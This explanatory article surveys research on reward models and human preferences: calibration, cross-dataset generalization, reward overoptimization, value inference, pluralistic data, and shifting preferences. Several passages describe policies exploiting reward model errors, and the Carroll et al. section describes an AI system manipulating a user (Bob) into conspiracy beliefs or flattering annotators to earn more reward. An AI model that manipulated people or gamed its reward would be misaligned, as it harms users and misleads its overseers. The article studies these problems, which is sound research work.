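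The last column measures calibration. When a well-calibrated model is 75% confident, it is right about three-quarters of the time. To see how calibration changes with distance from the training data, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words. With small changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and only with heavily garbled text did confidence catch up. The reward model was therefore most overconfident about responses slightly unlike its training data, which are the ones a policy produces as it starts to move away from that data. (The 65.7% figure is sometimes misquoted. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, attribute it to the random word changes, but it comes from translation.)

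The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs by flagging pairs in which both scores were low. With English prompts, this method rated a translated pair of summaries as less familiar than an English pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its moderate performance is unsurprising because it relies on the absolute level of the scores, which comparisons do not determine.

### Does the score depend on the request?

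When LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected. The model was apparently scoring the summaries largely without regard to the prompt. That works when one summary is simply better written, but it fails when the better response depends on what the user asked for.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark for such cases. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the only suitable one of the four. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half the pairs right, because whichever response it favored would suit one prompt and not the other.

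The best of 24 reward models and AI judges chose the matching response in 70.0% of pairs. When choosing among all four responses, a different model did best, at 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The model with the best score on pairs ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. The model with the best four-way result, a much larger language model that ranked all the responses at once, did so 16% of the time. Because models wrote both the prompts and the responses, the scores may not hold for requests from real users. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher score on RMGAP leads to a better policy.

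### Moving to another dataset

A new dataset usually changes the prompts, responses and annotators all at once. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. These are the accuracies for a model with 2 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
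|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

The model trained on Arena votes did little better than guessing on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. But the model trained on UltraFeedback, a much larger dataset labeled by GPT-4, predicted Arena votes as well as the Arena-trained model did. So models can transfer well to a dataset even when a model trained on that dataset transfers poorly to another.

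The study's main purpose was to compare ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by DPO. A policy trained with DPO can score a response by how much more likely it makes that response than the reference policy does. Across three language models and three training datasets, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, at about 77% on average. On other datasets, ordinary reward models averaged 66.3% and DPO's implied rewards 63.5%, with a gap of 7 points in the worst case. RMGAP shows a similar gap between two models from the same family, where the ordinary reward model scored 62.7% and the DPO policy 55.4%. One proposed explanation is that learning to write good responses is harder than learning to tell good responses from bad ones.

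A reward model can lose accuracy on a new dataset simply because that dataset is harder to predict. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% there and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. But a model trained directly on the Anthropic data scored only 72.6% on it, so training on a different dataset accounts for 11.6 points of the 18.3-point drop. The corresponding loss on UltraFeedback was 3.8 points.

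Sometimes a reward model scores higher on an unfamiliar dataset than a model trained on that dataset. A model trained on RAIL, a small dataset about responsible AI, scored 96.5% on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. But on RAIL, the PKU-SafeRLHF model scored 81.2%, almost 10 points below the model trained on RAIL.

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The large models often outperformed their small teachers on the dataset they were trained on, but this did not reliably predict how well they did on other datasets. They scored an average of 6.4 points lower on those datasets than large models trained on the datasets' own original labels. Large models trained on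 the first dataset's original labels, rather than the teacher's, still fell 5.2 points short, so the teacher's mistakes added only about 1.2 points.

The researchers reduced that extra loss to 0.2 points by penalizing changes in the large model's internal representations of the responses. The 5.2 points from switching datasets remained, and they cannot say how much of this came from the prompts, responses or annotators, because the datasets differed in all three. For example, preferred responses averaged 56 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 389 in HelpSteer3.

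### Jokes from three audiences

Humor is a useful test because people judge jokes by taste more than by facts. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) predicted which of two jokes people would prefer in three datasets. One came from Reddit votes, another came from paid assessors recruited through Scale AI, and the third consisted of 2,543 comparisons of AI-written one-liners on the researchers' own site, Humor Arena.

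They had a language model compare each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. A regression then learned how much each feature mattered to the audience:

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model was the most accurate on its own data and almost useless on the other datasets. The Scale AI model was not very accurate on any dataset, but it beat guessing by at least 14 points on all of them. Tikhonov and Ivanov conclude that some parts of humor, such as a clear punchline or a subverted expectation, appeal to most audiences, while others are specific to a community.

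The Reddit row is good evidence of something specific to Reddit, but that may not be taste, because votes there also depend on when a joke was posted and how many people saw it. The Scale AI row is consistent with shared taste but doesn't prove it. For example, suppose Reddit users vote for a familiar joke format, and jokes in this format usually have clear punchlines. A model trained on Reddit votes would learn to favor the format, which doesn't predict preferences elsewhere. A model trained on the preferences of people who like clear punchlines would still predict most Reddit votes, even though the two audiences like different things.

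The result also depends on the method. When the language model scored each joke separately on the same features, the model trained on Scale AI data got only 46% on Reddit. The two datasets differed in their jokes as well as their audiences, and the paper gives no margins of error for these tables.

Tikhonov and Ivanov used the Humor Arena preferences to choose jokes for an international contest with different judges. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. The preferences probably transferred well enough to help, but the system also generated 50 candidates for each task, and the ranking does not show how much the selection contributed. A developer who doesn't know the audience would be safer with a model like the Scale AI one than with the more accurate Reddit model.

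### How training moves beyond the data

The remaining shift occurs even if the prompts and the audience stay the same. As training raises the policy's score, its responses become less like the ones annotators compared. The responses improve at first. Later, the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates, and quality falls while the score keeps rising, a problem called overoptimization.

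Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, systematically measured how optimizing against a learned reward model affects the true reward. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimized against these, and tracked the true reward.

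Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta_R$ sets how quickly they erode. (Gao and colleagues call the second constant $\beta$, which here is the strength of the KL penalty.) The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_R - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_R = 0.4$, the curve looks like this:

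| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Here the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta_R d)$, with different constants. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

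Random error in the reward model explains only part of the pattern. Suppose each score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true reward then rises by half as much as the score, and it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to correlations that hold in the training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep adding points for length after the policy's answers are already longer than is useful.

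Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. A KL penalty acted like ending training early. It made the policy stop moving sooner but did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

The experiment leaves out annotator error. The 6-billion-parameter model's scores were correct by definition, whereas real annotators can reward flattery or confident mistakes. People's actual satisfaction could therefore start to fall earlier than the scores in these curves do.

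### How far can the data support training?

Later work also found overoptimization in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

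Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

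$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The square root appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 30,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. A KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise that limit, but it increases the risk of overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 8.7 and the limit to 4.2 standard deviations, an improvement of only 17%.

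Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best gain at each dataset size closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model they trained, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the result is stronger evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The gains came from selecting or reweighting existing responses, and the researchers have not yet tested the rule with human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

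### Can old comparisons train a newer model?

A developer with a new model can reuse comparisons of an older model's responses, which saves the cost of labeling. The main disadvantage is that the old pairs may not cover the choices that matter now. If the new model always answers the career prompt with concrete steps, an old comparison in which the labeler preferred concrete steps to general encouragement provides little guidance on which steps are best.

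Lin and colleagues trained a reward model once, on UltraFeedback, and used it to label new responses as the policy improved. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new training pair. On a benchmark judged by a language model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% before the first round, 13.6% after it and 13.9% after the second. When they labeled the responses with DPO's implied reward instead, the win rate reached only 11.1%.

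The old comparisons were still useful, but most of the gain came in the first round. Lin and colleagues did not test fresh labels, so their results do not show how much performance they lost by reusing the old ones.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of fresh labels from their formula. If a developer divides a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, the final true reward is

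$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta_R\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R\log d) + \beta_R\, d\log k$$

In the made-up example, one round to a distance of 8 gives a true reward of 1.35, while two rounds of 4 give 3.56. This calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. It is probably optimistic for many rounds, since the formula implies that improvement continues indefinitely. Still, the advantage of using more rounds agrees with the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, where collecting every judgment at the start sometimes failed.

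Before paying for a full new dataset, a developer can check the old reward model on a small sample. If people compare 400 pairs of the new model's responses, the margin of error for the reward model's accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points. At $0.50 per judgment, the check costs $200. If the accuracy is close to that on the old held-out pairs, that would be a reason to reuse the reward model, at least for the start of training.

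### Ensembles and early stopping

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using their average score or the lowest one. If three models score a response 2, 2 and −1, the average is 1 and the lowest is −1. Using the lowest score discourages responses whose scores vary widely between models, which are often unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues report that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but do not end it. Models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same mistake, such as scoring longer responses too highly, and their scores then won't differ enough to reveal it.

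Early stopping can apply to the reward model or to the policy. Le and colleagues tried it on a reward model, choosing the stopping point by the model's accuracy on the original dataset. In one setting, this raised accuracy on two other datasets by 2.3 and 1.5 points. Their penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised it by 6.7 and 3.1 points, but increased training time by about 14%.

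Stopping the policy's training early requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, such as periodic human comparisons, because the score does not show when quality starts to fall.

Another option is a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which such models picked better answers to unfamiliar academic questions than ordinary reward models did, with accuracy of 56.1% against 53.0% in one test. On RMGAP, however, prompted language models did no better than the best ordinary reward model on pairs and were much less consistent when the wording changed.

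### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. These comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so they don't test the reward model on the different outputs a policy may produce as it trains. Accuracy also counts every error equally, although policy training favors the errors that produce the highest scores.

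A reward model might give an extremely high score to one bad response in every 1,000. A random pair would contain such a response 0.2% of the time, so the flaw would lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling would select one of these bad responses 63% of the time.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps. If one reward model puts good responses 1 point ahead of bad ones and another puts them 0.01 points ahead, both have perfect accuracy. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the first multiplies the odds of a good response by about 22,000 and the second by 1.1. Rescaling all the scores would fix this example, but it would not help if the gaps were small only among the responses that the policy writes.

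In the studies that Liu and colleagues review, correlations between accuracy on common pairwise benchmarks and success at picking the best of several responses ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. One of the studies found that a moderately accurate reward model sometimes trained a better policy than a more accurate one. Held-out performance may still help in choosing between similar reward models trained on the same kind of data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two such models with the same held-out loss are about equally robust to optimization.

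A more direct test is to sample 4, 16 or 64 responses to each prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and have people compare it with an ordinary response. If people's preference for the selected response stops growing as the number of samples rises, optimizing the score further will bring little improvement. But even the best of 64 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 3.2, and reinforcement learning can reach much higher values. People therefore also need to judge the trained policy's responses at several points during training.

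## Do people's preferences carry over to other tasks, groups and times?

A reward model could predict every recorded choice correctly and still fail to predict what people would want in a different situation. A choice shows what someone preferred but rarely why, and what they would want elsewhere depends on the reason.

### The value or the surface feature?

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of them practice family medicine. An assistant booking the next appointment could look for a doctor who explains things or for another family doctor, and the past choices support both equally.

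Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give this example and build a test around such coincidences. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between two AI tools. The chosen tool always has the same value and the same surface feature, and the rejected tool always has a different value and feature. The test question then swaps the features:

| | One tool | The other tool |
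|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal (always chosen) | Treats people justly, informal |
| Test question | Avoids harm, informal | Treats people justly, formal |

A model follows the underlying value if it predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding tool. Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, models did this 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Forty examples worked no better than five, which makes sense because more examples of two features occurring together don't show which one matters. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

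Two studies with human participants tested whether the options expressed the intended values and features. In one, the researchers told participants which value a user held, and the participants predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the other, participants matched the two options to descriptions of their values and features in 98% of 210 trials. Unlike the models, these participants did not have to infer a value from ambiguous choices, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' 30%.

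The test question also has no certain answer, since a user who always picked the formal tool may really care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues call it a worst case that formality and harm avoidance always coincide in their data. They also put the choices in the prompt instead of training on them, and their models date from 2024 and 2025. A better model would not remove the problem with the data. One comparison between a formal tool and a harm-avoiding one would reveal more about the user than another 40 examples in which the two features go together.

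### From one task to the next

Yang and Liu (2026) built *ProcessPrefBench* from three months of real work conversations between two people and their AI assistants. They looked for remarks that implied a lasting standard. For example, one user told the assistant to focus a product analysis on who used the product and how, instead of on market shares. Six weeks later, the same user asked about another product without repeating the instruction. The benchmark contains 66 such cases.

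Three models answered each later request with no history, with the full earlier conversation, or with their own summary of the preference and an instruction to apply it. An AI judge gave 0 to answers that ignored the preference, 1 to answers that followed it superficially, and 2 to answers in which the preference changed the reasoning, organization, conclusion or delivery.

| | No history | Full conversation | Summarized preference |
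|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in preference score | – | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Answers with fabricated evidence | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.4% |

Even with the summary, the average score was only about 0.87 out of 2. The rise in fabricated evidence seems connected to the preferences themselves. In Yang and Liu's examples, the user's standard called for specific evidence, and the model supplied evidence that the materials did not support. The judge could not see the earlier conversation, so it also counted real details carried over from the old task as fabricated.

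The benchmark includes only cases where the users thought their preference should apply to the later task. It therefore measures whether models can apply a preference that carries over, but not how often preferences carry over. When the researchers told models to apply the preference only if it was relevant, the average score fell to about 0.77, even though the preference was relevant in every case. One user supplied 52 of the 66 cases, and one of the two users is also an author of the paper, so the results may not hold for other people.

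### Preferences the user never stated

Sometimes a model has to infer one preference from another. To test this, *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 invented users. Each user has ten preferences that come up in a long chat history and three more that follow from them. For example, a person who likes cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might also want natural cleaning products.

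The seven models scored lower on related preferences than on the ones in the user's history. With a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences, five models scored higher on related preferences than they had on the original ones without a reminder. These five could apparently infer the related preferences but often did not do so by default. The two GPT-5 models also improved with the reminder, but not enough to exceed their scores on the original preferences.

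Scores also fell when users implied a preference instead of stating it, and when the history grew from 2,000 tokens to 142,000. At the same total length, models did worse if more unrelated conversation came between the last sign of the preference and the question.

However, GPT-4.1 generated both the users and the links between their preferences. A real person may buy eco-friendly cosmetics because of sensitive skin but clean the bathroom with ordinary bleach. A model that recommended natural cleaning products would score well on the benchmark but be wrong about this person. Real users would have to confirm the links before the scores could measure how well models infer what people want.

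### What near-identical answers hide

People can only choose among the answers they see, which makes it hard to learn what different groups want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a developer shows both groups four secular replies, each group may split evenly among them. Their data will then look the same, and collecting more comparisons of this kind won't reveal the difference.

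To measure how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. One was an ordinary response from the language model Llama 3.3, and the other three expressed opposite values or a balance between them. Most prompts covered traditional against secular values and security against self-expression, two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the prompts, and an AI judge placed their answers on the same scales.

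People in every country varied widely on both scales, while nearly all the models' English answers favored secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out the times people chose the ordinary Llama response. People's scores also clustered around the balanced position, so many people outside the range may want answers only slightly different from those they get.

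The lack of variety is a more serious problem for collecting data. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from a model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasized security 30% of the time. Asking the model to write all four together so that they would "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The change also affected what models could learn. The researchers had an AI judge label responses to existing prompts according to one value at a time, then trained models on the labels. Models trained on independently sampled responses beat the original models only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models trained on responses written together won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of responses limits what models can learn from training. It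 doesn't show that people in any group would be happier with the trained models, because the same AI judge labeled the data and scored the results.

The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so a developer can see how groups differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that recorded choices can also show that two groups have similar preferences, whereas a model that relies on group labels may make every group look distinct.

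Writing responses together reveals only the differences that the instruction brings out. Four answers may express different values but be equally long and technical, in which case the data won't show how long or technical each group prefers answers to be.

### Matching a population on new questions

Some researchers train a model to reproduce the spread of opinion in a whole population. In one American survey, 54% of people called more spending on education a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority. A model that matches the population would give the first answer with a probability of 54% and the second with a probability of 34%.

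In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested whether a model trained to match the public's survey answers also matches them on new questions. Jo trained a small model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of about 1,500 survey questions. Before training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match. After training, it was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

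Much of that improvement may have little to do with learning opinions. Jo also left the model untrained and changed only how random its answers were, using one setting for every question. This reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving about half of the improvement from training.

The same doubt applies to the results across topics. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Jo plausibly attributes these gains to links between the topics, but a model that has only learned to spread its answers more widely could also improve on most topics.

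Training also had side effects. After learning the survey answers, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge. After similar training on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it did better on that test but told jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its stories. Larger models may be less prone to these side effects.

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) prompt a language model, without retraining it, to answer in the role of many different people. They then weight these simulated people so that their combined answers match a survey. On held-out questions from 14 American surveys, the average squared error was 0.014, which corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points in the share of people who gave an answer.

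In tests across countries, a varied set of simulated people could match a country's population better on average than a set created for that country. The local set helped on questions where cultures differ. A developer who sees a good average across countries can therefore miss errors on the questions where local data is most needed.

### When preferences change

Preference data record what people preferred when they answered. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls this a "static snapshot", because the training signal stays fixed while users and the world change.

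*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants to be healthier and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Newer data would show what she wants now, but not which request the assistant should follow.

The problem is harder when the AI causes the change. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's state of mind at step $t$, including their beliefs and preferences, and let $R_\theta(a)$ be the value of the AI's action $a$ as judged in that state. In another of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer and values seeing more at +100. If showing nothing is worth 0, three steps of conspiracy content can have any of these totals:

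| Whose judgment counts | Objective | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$ | −300 |
| Bob at each step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ | +100 |
| Bob at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{end}}}(a_t)$ | +300 |

A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time comes closest to scoring each step by Bob's judgment at that step. Over two steps, changing Bob gives the system the same total reward as leaving him as he is, but over three or more steps, changing him gives it more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change once and cannot change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

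They compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to using Bob's judgment at the end, because annotators choose between responses after reading them. A response that has flattered or misled an annotator has already affected the judgment used to reward it.

Using only the person's original preferences does not solve the problem. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's current views could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life throughout. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

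Planning over a shorter period helps with Bob but can make other problems worse. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead has an incentive to use clickbait, because its planning includes the immediate attention but not the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of their proposals allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. This protects Bob, but in his case it allows the AI only to do nothing. It could also block useful influence, such as a tutor's.

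These examples show what the objectives would reward, not how often real chatbots change people. Readers also can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is bad. If the system gave Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the table would be the same, but many people would approve of the change.

A developer could measure how a chatbot influences people's preferences by randomly giving some people access to it and asking everyone the same questions before and after. If preferences shifted more among those with access, the chatbot probably caused the difference. The developer could also ask people at the start which changes they would welcome. Those answers might still conflict with what people say afterward, and the experiment would not show which answers to follow.

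### Norms instead of preferences

One response is to stop treating preferences as the goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. They think RLHF already largely works this way. A contractor who compares two replies to the career prompt is probably not looking for career advice, but judges which reply would be more helpful to someone who is. The choice is therefore evidence about a standard of helpfulness rather than about the contractor's own wishes.

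Wishes and standards can conflict. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but they are not enough to decide what the chatbot should do, because the copyright holders also have a claim.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values change without manipulating them and respects other people's interests. It might remind Alice of her earlier request and then let her decide. It would also have a reason not to manipulate Bob, even if he would be satisfied afterward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider a fitted reward suitable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can readily weigh cost against comfort.

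*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences leave out the reasons for a change. When a society comes to reject slavery, preference data would show that people's choices changed, but not the moral arguments that make the change an improvement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate the norms it should follow. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also calls for fair deliberation among these people. But *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that people who discuss the same norms and observations can still disagree, partly because they interpret the facts differently. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of 281 papers, found that the papers often don't clearly define the population whose norms they mean.

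Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people who disagree can often use different systems, since one person's assistant need not affect anyone else. When people have to share a system, they may find it easier to agree on principles than on a common scale for comparing everyone's preferences. If people have not negotiated, a developer could use the norms they would probably have agreed to.

That last option requires predicting what people would accept, so it still needs evidence about their preferences. Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about cases. Two people may both want an assistant to respect Alice's autonomy, but one may think this means ordering the fast food and the other keeping to her original request. Written norms at least let people see the rule and object to it, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model. A developer would still have to ask them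 about cases like Alice's to find out whether they understand the rule the same way.
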